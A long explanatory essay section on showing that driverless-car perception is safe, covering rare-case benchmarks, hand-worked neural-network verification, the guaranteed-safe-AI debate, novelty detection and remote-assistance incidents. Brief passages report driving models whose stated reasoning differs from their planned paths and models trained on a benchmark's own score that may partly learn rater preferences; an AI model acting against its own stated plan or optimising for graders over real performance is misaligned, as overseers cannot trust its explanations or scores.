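Several of the fourteen concerns apply directly to rare cases. The data will always leave out part of the ODD, the world changes after training, and nobody knows what the network will output in a situation missing from the tests. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, and that some cases, such as a heavily hidden pedestrian, may be too hard for any single type of sensor. Developers therefore can't predict where the network will fail from rarity alone.

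The list revises nine concerns that a group at Bosch published in 2020. A publicly funded German project has used the concerns to organise safety arguments and develop countermeasures. The revised paper describes problems but not solutions, because a countermeasure has to suit a particular system.

One method is used to find influences on performance that experts have not listed. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, applied it to a lidar system with a neural network, using about 20,000 data instances, mostly from European highways. Experts first name the conditions they expect to cause misses, such as reflections or one object hiding another. A program then learns from labelled recordings how often the system misses objects under each combination of these conditions.

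The program then examines new recordings and flags each object whose outcome was surprising given the listed conditions, for example an outcome among the rarest 5% in the earlier data. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene are surprising, experts study the scene. They may decide that it was chance, or they may notice a condition missing from the list, such as dense traffic or cars loaded on a trailer. They add any missing condition and check whether fewer scenes remain surprising.

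This gives engineers a systematic way to find some of their omissions, and it can also reveal labelling errors. But it needs labels that show what the sensor missed, and it can find only conditions that occur in the recordings. For example, if nobody in the recordings wears yellow, it can't reveal whether yellow clothing affects perception.

### The reply from generalisation

Koopman accepts that human drivers can extrapolate well beyond their experience and that they often slow down simply because something feels wrong, but he doubts that machine learning has comparable common sense. Defenders of learned systems can object that the purpose of learning is to handle cases missing from the data. On this view, a network that has learned what an obstacle is should brake for a crocodile even if its training images included none, just as a person who has never met one on the road would.

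Safety does not require every situation to appear in the training data, but developers still have to measure how well a particular system generalises.

Vision-language models are a major source of current hope because they are trained on very large collections of images and text, which cover many things missing from driving data. In an end-to-end system, such a model may plan the car's path itself, sometimes after writing out its reasoning.

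*Fail2Drive* measures generalisation by comparing pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard Carla scenario and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changed routes cover 17 new classes of scenario. On these routes, the success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8% lower than on the standard routes. The table shows the four strongest models and a rule-based program that receives the true positions of objects from the simulator and was extended to handle the new scenarios.

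| Driving model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (a vision-language model) | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (receives true object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based program's results show that the changed routes were drivable. The learned models generalised unevenly. Three of the four strongest models still stopped properly at signs partly covered by snow or stickers. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with human-like legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles. When a wall painted with a picture of a road blocked the way, all four scored close to zero, including TransFuser++, which uses lidar.

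PlanT 2.0's score at one type of roadworks fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. The model had the exact position of every object, so better perception would not have helped. It had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around obstacles. *BLUE* (2026) reports a small improvement from a later model based on SimLingo, which succeeded on 59.0% of the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these numbers apply to real roads, since Carla's images are only partly realistic.

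Specialised training can weaken a model's general knowledge. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), fine-tuning a small vision-language model on ordinary driving raised its accuracy on ordinary cases from 12.4% to 58.3%, but reduced it on rare ones from 50.3% to 32.4%. Some models built for driving did no better than general models on the rare cases.

Driving models that write out their reasoning often don't act on it, which limits how much the reasoning helps. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 unusual scenarios recorded over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. It scored planned paths against several acceptable and unacceptable manoeuvres. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best model without reasoning. Scores from 3 to 5 correspond to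 faults such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below two of the three models without reasoning. The models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Alpamayo 2 carried out everything in its written plan in only 14% of scenarios. Across all the reasoning models, at least one stated action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of cases. When the two disagreed, the written plan was usually better. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) found a different problem with the earlier Alpamayo 1.5. In a simulator, halving the influence of the model's written reasoning brought its planned paths closer to the recorded drives. The two results are compatible, because a model can ignore good reasoning in some scenes and follow bad reasoning in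 others. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will drive sensibly.

### High scores on collected rare cases

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo released *WOD-E2E*, a collection of 4,021 segments of real long-tail driving, each 20 seconds long. To see how rare such situations are, they applied their selection rules to a separate 6.4 million miles of driving. The rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03%.

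In the benchmark, a model plans the car's path for the five seconds after a critical moment. Human raters have scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, at least one of which is acceptable. If the model's path stays close enough to a rated one, it receives that path's score. At higher speeds, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with somewhat wider limits after five. Beyond those limits the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

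Published scores in Waymo's challenge have risen steadily. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), the leading entry in 2025, reached 7.99 on the hidden test set. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.079 in May 2026, and Seo and Joa reported 8.135 in October. For comparison, the paths that the recorded vehicles took score 8.13, but on the validation set, where models tend to score higher. An early version of *Poutine*, for example, scored 8.12 on the validation set and 7.91 on the test set.

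Seo and Joa's system scored 8.30 on most of that validation set, higher than the recorded driving scored on the whole set. The system may plan better than the original drivers, or it may be better at matching the raters' preferences. Poutine and DriveMA both used the benchmark's own score as a training reward, on 479 rated scenes. This reward training raised one version of DriveMA from 7.80 to 8.01. The improvement carried over to hidden scenes, so it was not memorisation, but part of it may come from learning what the raters like.

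The average also hides serious failures. A model could average 8 by scoring 8 in every scene, or by scoring 10 in two-thirds of them and 4 in the rest. Even a path that runs into a pedestrian scores at least 4. The larger version of DriveMA scored higher than the smaller one overall, but lower on the "Spotlight" scenes, which the researchers chose by hand for their difficulty (7.17 versus 7.25).

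These results are evidence about uncollected cases if those cases resemble the collected ones. Xu and colleagues sorted driving logs into eleven categories, using rules for each. The rules for construction zones include people in uniform directing traffic, so they might well pick out the road worker with the stop sign. But the rules rely on objects that Waymo's software had already detected and tracked, so they are likely to miss scenes in which the software detected nothing. For the Spotlight scenes, the researchers used a language model to search for particular rare objects, which somebody had to think of beforehand.

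Suppose a model handled all 1,505 test segments without a failure, and the segments were a random sample of the rare miles that the selection rules find. By the zero-failure bound, it could still fail in 0.2% of such segments. If each segment counts as a whole mile, which is generous, and 0.03% of miles qualify, the model could fail as often as once in 1.7 million miles. That rate excludes failures in situations that the eleven categories' rules don't select.

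A benchmark of deliberately new kinds of scenario, such as *Fail2Drive*, tests generalisation more directly, but the relevant sample size is the number of kinds. A model that mastered all 17 classes could still fail at 16% of further kinds, even if the 17 were a random sample of all unusual scenarios, which they are not because people invented them. Publishing the scenarios also makes them less new. The benchmark's rules forbid training on them, but Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that large models may already have been trained on similar objects, and that tracing this is impractical.

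## What formal verification of a perception network proves

Formal verification is appealing when test cases are scarce because it proves a statement about every image in a set, including images nobody has tried, while a test shows what a network does with only one. Engineers have to define both the set and the statement mathematically. Because nobody can write "detects every pedestrian" as a rule about pixels, they prove narrower properties instead.

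The most common one is local robustness. Engineers take an image x that they already have and a small number ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The property requires the label to stay the same when each pixel becomes brighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others, but that label may still be wrong.

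### A proof by hand

Take a camera with two pixels, whose brightness values x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, and a network with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

The network reports a stop sign if the score y is above zero. For the image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6.

Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so their sum is at least 0.8 and their difference at most 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and all of the infinitely many images in that range keep the label. This method, called interval bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer instead of a single image.

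If each pixel may change by up to 0.2, the same steps give a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2. Because this bound is negative, the calculation leaves open whether any image loses the label. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that the neurons share their inputs. The first neuron falls to 0.6 only if x₁ is 0.4, and the second rises to 0.6 only if x₁ is 0.8, so no image does both.

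A tighter method keeps each bound as a formula in x₁ and x₂. The first neuron equals x₁ + x₂ throughout this range. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and over that range a straight line lies on or above the second neuron's output:

h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15

Substituting both into the score gives

y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.35

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.1, so the label is safe after all.

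With changes of up to 0.25, even this bound falls below zero. An exact method splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise, the second neuron outputs zero, and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.3. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. The table gives the lowest score that each method can guarantee.

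| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Intervals | Straight-line bounds | Splitting into cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | All three methods prove it |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Intervals leave it undecided |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0.1 | Only splitting proves it |
| 0.35 | −0.8 | −0.35 | −0.1 | False: the image (0.6, 0.05) loses the label |

Each neuron that might or might not be active can double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Practical tools split one neuron at a time and drop a case as soon as they can settle it with a bound that takes less computation. A larger ε leaves more neurons uncertain, so the computation required for a proof depends on the size of the change as well as the size of the network.

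### What current tools can prove

Approximate methods include intervals, straight-line bounds and zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes that capture some of the links between neurons. These methods can prove a property but can't disprove it. Exact methods settle every case, given enough time. They include branch and bound, the case-splitting just described, and mixed-integer programming, which uses a general-purpose solver for the on-or-off choices.

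*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares thirteen tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases, and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Splitting makes a large difference even on small networks. On networks with 300 neurons that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties and refuted the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved 54.

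The results for α,β-CROWN on five sets of problems show how much the difficulty varies.

| Network | Size | Allowed inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
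| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | Every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 inputs | Small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Every pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, apparently out of 255 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG16 result is impressive because the network is so large, but Ladner and colleagues do not say how large the changes were, and a proof about one pixel is far easier than a proof about all of them. The YOLO detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 770 times as many inputs. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, the networks closest to a driverless car's task of reading signs.

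The people who set the problems often removed easy cases or those with known counterexamples, so these counts are not success rates for typical images. A better guide is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves local robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, one network trained to make such proofs easier classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Across six networks, 5% of the attempted proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

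The tools also give wrong answers. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. A false proof comes to light only when somebody finds a counterexample, and the problem-setters had already removed most images for which an attack could find one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

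### A new scene lies outside every proof

Suppose a developer has a million images of pedestrians in grey coats and proves local robustness around each one for changes of up to 8/255. A grey coat might have red, green and blue values of 120, 120 and 120, and a yellow one 230, 210 and 40, so turning the coat yellow changes each value by at least 80. The proofs cover changes of up to 8 in each value. No image of the yellow coat therefore lies in any of the million neighbourhoods, and the proofs don't address the early detector's trouble with yellow clothing.

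Even the next frame of the same video is usually outside the set of images the proof covers. If a person in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels along the coat's left edge change from nearly white to nearly black.

Each proof of this kind establishes a great deal about images very close to one the developer already has. More proofs do not provide coverage of unseen scenarios, because the developer still has to find images of those scenarios. Certified accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because like any other test-set result it applies only to new images from the same source.

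Researchers study local robustness because an attacker may alter an image very slightly so that the network misreads it. A proof of local robustness rules out every such alteration up to ε. The road worker's hand-held sign is a different problem, because the network may correctly label it "stop sign" and keep that label under every small change, while the car still treats it as fixed in the ground.

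### Changes to the scene

Researchers have tried to widen the set of images by describing changes that happen in the world. The simplest is a change in brightness, which adds the same number t to every pixel instead of letting each pixel vary separately. In the two-pixel network, x₁ − x₂ then stays at 0.2 and the score is 0.6 + 2t. Brightening the image by 0.35 provably cannot remove the label, even though separate changes of 0.35 can. Rotation also has one parameter, the angle. A simple fog model blends each pixel with grey according to its distance from the camera.

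These proofs can cover large, visible changes to an image, but only those described by the formula used in the proof. If real fog also scatters light from oncoming headlamps and the formula for fog omits this, the proof doesn't cover that effect. A proof about brightening an image also doesn't cover the appearance of a new object, because brightening doesn't add one.

When nobody has a formula for a change to an image, a generative network can learn the change from examples. In one VNN-COMP problem set, such a network generates slanted handwritten digits, and verification tools must prove or refute that a second network classifies them correctly. The best tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting 8. The proofs cover only the slants that the generator produces, which may not include every slant found in real handwriting.

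Another set, MetaRoom, covers small camera movements indoors. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of the room to calculate how each pixel can change as the camera moves or turns. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted 6, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. The proofs also depend on the scan, so they no longer apply if someone moves a chair into view.

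### A model of the camera and the scene

A more ambitious proof starts from the physical situation and derives the images the camera could produce. One VNN-COMP problem set does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A generative network turns these inputs into an image, which the controller turns into a steering command. Verification tools check whether the command stays within a stated margin of a simple linear rule. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

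Each of these proofs covers a whole range of positions and headings, which is much closer to what an airport operator would want to know than robustness around one photograph. Reducing the image to four numbers also makes the proof manageable. The open-world uncertainty is now in the generator, because the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If it never learned to draw snow, a parked fuel truck or a freshly painted line, no values of the two extra numbers will produce them.

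A related set of cases concerns the distance to a vehicle ahead. One network draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved that the two distances agree in 8 of the 21 cases, disproved it in 12 and left one undecided. A proof shows that the distances agree for artificial pictures, but because the networks were trained together, both could still make the same error on real ones.

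### Contracts between perception and control

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof. They assume that the perception component's error stays within some limit, an assumption called a perception contract, and prove that the controller is safe whenever the assumption holds.

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react, including the wait for the next camera frame, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It travels about 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, or 20.7 metres in total. If the contract limits the error in the measured distance to a stationary obstacle to 2 metres, the controller can brake once the measured distance falls to 22.7 metres. The true distance is then at least 20.7 metres, so the car can stop in time, whatever the obstacle looks like.

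Verification tools can handle the controller's part of such an argument well when a few numbers describe the situation. In one VNN-COMP benchmark set, where the properties must hold throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions, the best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. In another, they proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a simulated drone's controller and refuted the rest. Those proofs rely on a small neural network that approximates the drone's motion, so an error in the approximation could invalidate them.

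For the car, the contract now carries the open-world uncertainty. It has to guarantee that the perception component detects the obstacle in the first place. Littlewood and Strigini describe how to account for such an assumption, using the term "assumption coverage" for the probability P(A) that it holds. An assessor who counts every violation as a failure gets

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if A holds) + 1 − P(A)

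A perfect proof reduces the first term to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. If the target is one failure in 100 million miles, the contract may be broken at most once in that distance. By the zero-failure bound, showing this from driving alone takes 300 million miles without a violation.

The contract still helps because engineers can look for violations in recorded drives without waiting for crashes, and can redesign the controller to tolerate the errors they find most often. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of division where tests on separate components can establish P(A). Such tests are practical for a brake valve with a few known ways to fail, but the test sets for a perception component are still unrepresentative.

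### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general, using three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. One co-author, the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, had already worked on verified AI, and the paper names his programme as a central example of the approach.

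They first argue that testing is weak evidence of safety. If a car drives a million miles safely, the result may no longer apply once other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They also compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

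Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers have already written models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers, in settings that they know or control. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, and suggest that AI could help to build those models.

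Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares proposals that need a model of human biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Biology is an extreme case, and physics describes a braking car much better than a cell. But a proof about the car also depends on the conditions to which the laws of physics are applied, and the laws of friction can't be used to predict that somebody has spilled oil around the next bend. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the general point, and would infer such conditions from observation, with an allowance for uncertainty.

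They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they say, and the guarantee then becomes weaker accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If the model is wrong once in a million steps (ε = 10⁻⁶), the guarantee for one hour is only 96.5%. Meeting Sifakis's target of one failure in 100 million hours would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The formula is sound, but establishing ε by observation takes at least as much driving as measuring the failure rate directly.

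People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier should check them all. This avoids assigning each behaviour a probability. But if the set includes stepping off the kerb at any moment, the car in the braking example can't pass anyone on the pavement at 50 km/h, because it needs 20.7 metres to stop. Engineers who want the car to keep moving have to exclude some behaviours, and the proof then doesn't cover a pedestrian who does one of them.

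They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may apply to the advanced systems they have in mind, but a driverless car can kill someone because it misunderstands the street.

Their strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a mileage total, whose assumptions are easy to overlook, but it doesn't make the beliefs true. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses formal methods, warns that such guarantees are only as good as the model.

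More recent work has not settled the disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that systems should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured. If the error is measured in situations the system has already met, the result may not hold in new ones. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe, because errors can enter at other stages, from observation to the execution of a plan.

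Littlewood and Strigini identified the underlying difficulty in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product or environment may differ. A proof can also contain an error, and an assessor who discovers one learns nothing about how often the system will fail. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the problem of errors, but saw no such remedy for differences between the description and reality. Builders of mechanical structures guard against such differences by adding a margin, such as making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. Software often has no quantity comparable to stress to which a margin could be added. The braking controller has one, since it can start to brake a few metres early, but extra metres can't compensate for a kind of road sign that the model leaves out.

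Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no examples at the time. A braking controller with a few inputs is now a plausible candidate, but a perception network on a city street is neither small nor well understood. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of a world model or monitor them while the system runs. For a car, monitoring would mean detecting that the street no longer matches the model before this causes a crash.

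## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation

Developers would not have to test a car on every kind of situation if the car could detect unfamiliar ones and respond safely. Abrecht and colleagues suggest such monitoring as a possible safeguard against road signs that a network was not trained on. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, describes the same approach for robots in general. The machine detects that its training did not prepare it for a situation, enters a safe holding pattern (a car might pull over, or a drone might circle), and waits for a human to resolve the problem.

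A program gives each scene a novelty score. If the score passes a threshold, the car slows down or stops, and it may ask a remote operator for help.

### Four ways to score novelty

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a number zₖ for each class it knows and converts these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm if the network's highest class probability is low. Suppose a network trained without electric scooters sees a scooter rider and computes scores of 5 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car. Softmax converts these scores into a 98% probability of "pedestrian", so there is no alarm. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, none of which is "something else". Koopman says that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases and considers the problem far from solved.

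Another score measures distance from the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called a feature vector, x. If the training examples of a class have mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes their spread, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Koopman describes a system that has learned from dry and wet roads. A frozen road may lie far from both groups, which makes it easy to flag. A damp road lies between them and may look like an ordinary member of either. The score also depends on which features the network has learned. If they don't capture whether a pole is fixed in the ground, the road worker's hand-held stop sign will be close to ordinary stop signs.

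Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. This detects unfamiliar situations when the training data don't determine the answer and the networks give different ones. But networks trained on the same images can all make the same error, such as mistaking a yellow coat for a road sign.

Comparing sensors doesn't require networks that can recognize novelty. If lidar detects a solid surface where the camera network reports open road, something is wrong, whatever the object is. This comparison wouldn't catch the error with the hand-held sign, though, because the camera and lidar would both detect a person, a pole and a sign, and the system would misinterpret the combination.

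### Results on road scenes

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects in camera images. One of its test sets has 100 images with objects missing from standard street data, such as animals and unusual vehicles. Each detector scores every pixel, and the researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the pixels on unfamiliar objects. They then count how many other pixels it flags by mistake.

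| Detector | Other pixels flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91% |
| DenseHybrid (2022) | 10% |

Later entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard are below 5%. DenseHybrid succeeds partly because its developers trained it on street images into which they had pasted objects from another dataset, so its training included examples of unfamiliar objects.

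These rates are hard to convert into a number of alarms on the road. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of pixels might flag a small patch in every image or the whole of one image in twenty. Every image in this test set also contains an unfamiliar object, so the results don't show how often a detector would raise an alarm during ordinary driving.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Suppose a much better detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm in only 1% of familiar ones. If one scene in 100,000 is novel, then in 10 million scenes the detector would catch 95 of the 100 novel ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

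| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 novel scenes | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 familiar scenes | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

There are about 1,050 false alarms for each true one, because familiar scenes are so much more common.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more novel scenes. If the scores of familiar and novel scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that cuts false alarms to one in 100,000 familiar scenes also cuts the detection rate from 95% to 38%. There would still be more than two false alarms for each correct one.

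Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what the car does in response. If each scene covers a tenth of a mile, the original detector raises a false alarm about every ten miles. Stopping in traffic that often would be dangerous, but slowing down briefly might be acceptable. The car in the earlier braking example needs 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h.

Asking a human is also possible at this scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars driving over 4 million miles a week, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. With the hypothetical detector, each assistant would receive a false alarm roughly every 106 seconds. They could keep up if each alarm took a few seconds, but people who dismiss a thousand false alarms for each real problem may not recognise the real one.

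### The limits of learning what is unfamiliar

Developers of a detector have plenty of familiar scenes but no representative sample of unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learning method can succeed under these conditions. They call the problem learnable if the method can perform arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the amount of familiar data grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

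Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone has been proved impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a parked van hides the lower half of a stop sign's pole, so the same image could show a fixed sign or a hand-held one. The best response depends on how often each occurs, which a system can't learn from training data that contain only fixed signs.

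Even without such overlap, learning can fail when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the available detectors have limited complexity. Fang and colleagues also found conditions that make learning possible, such as a finite set of inputs with no overlap and a rich enough choice of detectors. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that a guarantee about unlimited data is little help with a realistic training set. The negative results concern the worst case, so a particular detector may still work well on particular streets, but its developers need evidence that it does.

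Testers face the same problem when they measure the share of novel scenes that the detector catches, because they can use only kinds of scene that somebody has already thought of or recorded. Suppose they keep 50 kinds of object out of the training data and the detector catches all 50. By the zero-failure bound, it could still miss about 6% of other kinds. The true figure could be higher, because the objects that people think of most easily may also be the easiest to detect.

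Novelty scores also don't measure danger. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets a new kind of sign requiring drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for another that means "stop", the car still behaves correctly. A scene in which a child runs out between parked cars may be entirely familiar to the network and far more dangerous. If one novel scene in 100 is dangerous, the detector in the example raises about 100,000 alarms for each dangerous novel scene it catches, and it isn't designed to catch familiar dangers.

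### Stopping safely

A car that detects a problem still needs to respond safely. If it can't continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping at the side of the road. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says it assumes in its safety requirements that a remote assistant may not answer. If that happens, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox also say that their cars can pull over without a connection.

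*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without the guidance it requested. A car that has misread a roadworks layout may be unable to locate the edge of the road.

Stopping in a live lane is easier but can cause a collision or block an ambulance. Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, which relies on a human to take over.

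### Four conditions for remote help

Koopman considers today's robotaxis a combination of computer and human driver, and doubts that they are viable for general use without remote assistants. On this view, Waymo's crash record describes the cars and the assistants together. He gives four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

- The car has to know when to ask for help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request. A live picture may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit by the car.
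- The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds, while traffic keeps moving.
- The assistant's mistakes have to be rare enough, because the car often has no means of correcting them.

The last condition was not met in the Austin school-bus incident of January 2026. The operators that answered Markey said their cars can reject unsafe advice, but the Waymo car in Austin acted on the assistant's wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), places the assistant in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning.

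Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case in which a remote assistant's bad command sent a Waymo into an intersection. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

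In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic signals began failing at noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at the intersections. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later.

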